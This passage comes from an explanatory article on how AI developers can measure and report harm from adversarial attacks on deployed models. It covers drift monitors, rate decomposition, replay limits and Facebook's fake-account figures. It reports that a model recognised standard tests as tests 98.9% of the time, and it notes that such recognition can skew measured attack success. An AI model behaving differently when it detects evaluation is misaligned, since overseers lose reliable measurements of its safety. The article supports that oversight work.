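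| Signals | Quiet | More attacks, succeeding about as often as before | Accounts behind the increase |
| Quiet | Signals | A weaker system during a lull in attacks | Recent changes to the model and its safeguards |
| Signals | Signals | A weaker system, a new attack method, or a campaign the detector misses | This month's prompts on the previous model |

A change in the grader, the model that decides which replies are harmful, can also trigger alarms on both charts. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial tools that draft clinical notes, in which changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. They recommend regularly rescoring a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled, where a change in the scores means the grader has changed.

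The closest published design is *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), which monitors models that predict, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis. It also uses two monitors. One tracks only the inputs, such as patients' ages. The other tracks how unusual the prediction errors are, after giving more weight to past cases that resemble the current ones.

Each monitor works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against a hypothesis. The first monitor tests the hypothesis that the inputs haven't changed. The second tests the hypothesis that only the mix of inputs has changed and that the weights correct for this. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars, so an alarm set at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely.

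In one experiment on American medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after the 500th case without making the predictions less reliable. A standard monitor raised an alarm anyway, but the weighted monitor did not. When they instead changed the relationship between inputs and outcomes, the weighted monitor took an average of 116 cases to detect the change. An existing method that tracks errors directly, with comparable protection against false alarms, took 537.

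Their rules for reading the alarms need changing before an AI developer could use them. When only the input monitor signals, they treat the shift as mild or benign, because the adjustment has absorbed it. The campaign month would count as mild or benign despite its 396 extra harms, so the developer also needs a crude chart of harms. When both monitors signal, they conclude that the inputs have shifted too far for the adjustment to handle. But both monitors could also signal because an attack campaign and a weaker model arrived in the same month. Their tests also used small neural networks on tables and images, where nobody was trying to defeat the model.

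### Splitting a rise between mix and success rate

When both charts signal, people will ask how much of the rise came from each cause. In the month with a 6% adversarial share and a 2% success rate, the crude rate rises from 29.8 to 129.4 per 100,000 requests, an increase of 99.6. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a formula for splitting the difference between two death rates into a part due to the populations' ages and a part due to the death rates at each age. The same formula can split this increase into a part due to the adversarial share and a part due to the success rate.

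Let the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the baseline and the current month, and let a bar mark the average of the two. Then

mix part = (p₁ − p₀)·(ā − b̄)

rate part = p̄·(a₁ − a₀) + (1 − p̄)·(b₁ − b₀)

The adversarial share rose by 4 percentage points, and the average gap between the two classes' harm rates is 1.5% minus 0.01%, or 1.49%. Multiplying these gives an increase of 59.6 harms per 100,000 from the change in mix. The adversarial success rate rose by 1 percentage point, which, multiplied by the average adversarial share of 4%, adds 40.0. The harm rate on ordinary requests didn't change, so it adds nothing. The two parts add up to the full increase of 99.6.

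The formula's use of averages is a convention, and other choices give very different answers:

| Method | From mix | From success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first, at baseline rates | 39.6 | 60.0 |
| Change the success rate first, at the baseline mix | 79.6 | 20.0 |
| Kitagawa's averages | 59.6 | 40.0 |

The answers differ because 40.0 of the extra harms per 100,000 would not have happened without both changes. They came from extra attackers who succeeded only because the success rate had also doubled. The observed-to-expected ratio implicitly uses the first method, so it attributes all of these harms to the success rate. Kitagawa's formula divides them equally between the two changes.

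None of the three methods shows what caused the change in the harm rate. Kitagawa's split would be 59.6 and 40.0 whether or not the model's weakness attracted the extra attackers, and whether the model got worse or the attackers got better. It's best to publish the split as a description of what changed and investigate the reasons separately.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* warns that race might be a significant predictor of who is poor, yet a change in racial composition might explain little of the change in the poverty rate between two years. Similarly, in the weaker-model month, whether a prompt is adversarial is still an excellent predictor of harm, but the adversarial share stayed at 2%, so it explains none of the rise. A developer who says that attackers cause most of its harm may be right without having explained why harm went up.

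### The limits of replay and fixed attack sets

Replay regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't show what users would have done next. If the old model refused early and the user left, the stored conversation ends there, even if the user would have continued with a more compliant model.

The firmer and softer models from the earlier example both led attackers to send twice as many prompts. Replaying the 20,000 stored adversarial prompts would give the wrong forecast for both:

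| | Firmer model | Softer model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.5% | 1% |
| Harms forecast by replay | 198 | 298 |
| Harms after release | 298 | 498 |

Replay would predict a one-third drop in harm from the firmer model, which actually leaves the total unchanged, and no change from the softer model, which actually adds 200 harms. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. That result is reassuring about average traffic, but it may not hold for attackers, who have more reason than most users to adapt.

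Rare harms are also easy to miss. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Skewing the sample helps if the stored requests include the kind that triggers the failure, but not if the failure depends on a feature the old product didn't have.

Replay is harder still for agents, because their actions can change other systems. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank simulates conversations with its customer service agents before release. The paper reports that a batch of 100 simulated conversations takes under ten minutes and has exposed failed tool calls. But the bank uses mock versions of any tool that could change a customer's records, so the simulation doesn't test the real side effects, and the bank still relies on live results to decide what to deploy.

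OpenAI has made its simulated tools more realistic by giving them past tool responses and copies of the original code. A model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. A model that couldn't tell them apart would do so 50% of the time. The transcripts came from OpenAI employees' coding work, so the result doesn't show how well the tools would simulate an attack.

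Fixed attack sets avoid some of these problems, since testers can include as many attacks of each kind as they need. But models may recognise that someone is testing them. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It classed at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The standard tests mostly covered coding, mathematics and deceptive behaviour, so jailbreak prompts might be harder to recognise as tests. If a model does recognise them and refuses more often as a result, the measured attack success rate will be too low.

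A fixed set also loses value as developers use it. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a sealed set of clinical test cases is no longer independent once its results guide revisions, even if the cases are rotated. A developer who trains a model until it resists 1,000 stored jailbreaks has shown only that it resists those. To show that it resists others, the developer would need to test it on attacks that weren't used in development.

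### Facebook's fake accounts as a precedent

Facebook faced a similar choice of figures in 2019. The Associated Press (2019) reported in *Facebook* that the company had removed 1.2 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2018 and 2.2 billion in the first quarter of 2019. Fortune (2019) noted that the second figure was close to the site's 2.38 billion monthly users. Because automated attacks had inflated the count, Schultz pointed readers to prevalence, the share of active accounts that are fake. This was good advice for anyone who wanted to know how many fakes users might encounter.

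But prevalence had also risen. Silverman (2019), in *Facebook Removed 2 Billion Fake Accounts*, reported that Facebook's estimate of fake accounts had gone up to 5% of active accounts, from between 3% and 4%. Facebook's detection could have weakened, attacks could have become more frequent, or attackers could have improved. Removal and prevalence figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and Facebook published no adjusted figure that might have.

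Facebook probably couldn't have calculated an attack success rate. Schultz explains that the company blocks whole ranges of internet addresses before anyone can open an account, so it "literally can't know" how many attempts it has stopped. An AI developer has the same problem with people it has banned, but it can count every prompt that reaches the system, so it's in a better position to publish the rate than Facebook was.

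Prevalence also included harmless mistakes, such as profiles set up for pets, so Schultz recommended reading it alongside other measures of abuse. An AI harm rate also needs to be read alongside other measures if it counts a mildly rude reply and usable weapons advice as one harm each.

### What AI developers publish now

OpenAI's replay study gives production harm rates for several models, and OpenAI registered its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before checking them against GPT-5.4's live traffic. But it published the production rates without the share of prompts that were adversarial.

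OpenAI reports in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real traffic and from people hired or invited to attack the models. This is useful evidence of the model's robustness, but it is not a harm rate and doesn't show how much harm users will experience.

Futurum Group's analyst review *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes another comparison from the system card. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as Sol. These tasks probably included few attempts at misuse, so they provide little evidence about how well either model resists attack.

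Other companies' practice is harder to establish. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Seven explicitly described monitoring users and six described monitoring outputs. The review doesn't record whether companies publish harm rates or adversarial shares, and a framework is an unlikely place to find monthly statistics. A developer may publish both figures elsewhere, but the review contains no evidence that this is common.

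Outsiders can't easily measure the adversarial share, the attack success rate or the ordinary harm rate. OpenAI's alignment blog acknowledges that evaluators outside the labs generally can't see real conversations, because those are private. But a company could publish all three figures without releasing any conversations. It would also need to state which versions of the detector and grader it used, and how many requests they covered.

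Developers might reasonably worry that publishing a high attack success rate would attract attackers. They could delay the figures by a few months, or give them first to a regulator or an independent auditor. Delayed figures would be useless for responding to an ongoing attack, but developers can already see their own traffic. Outsiders mainly need the figures to check promises and compare systems, which they can still do after a delay.
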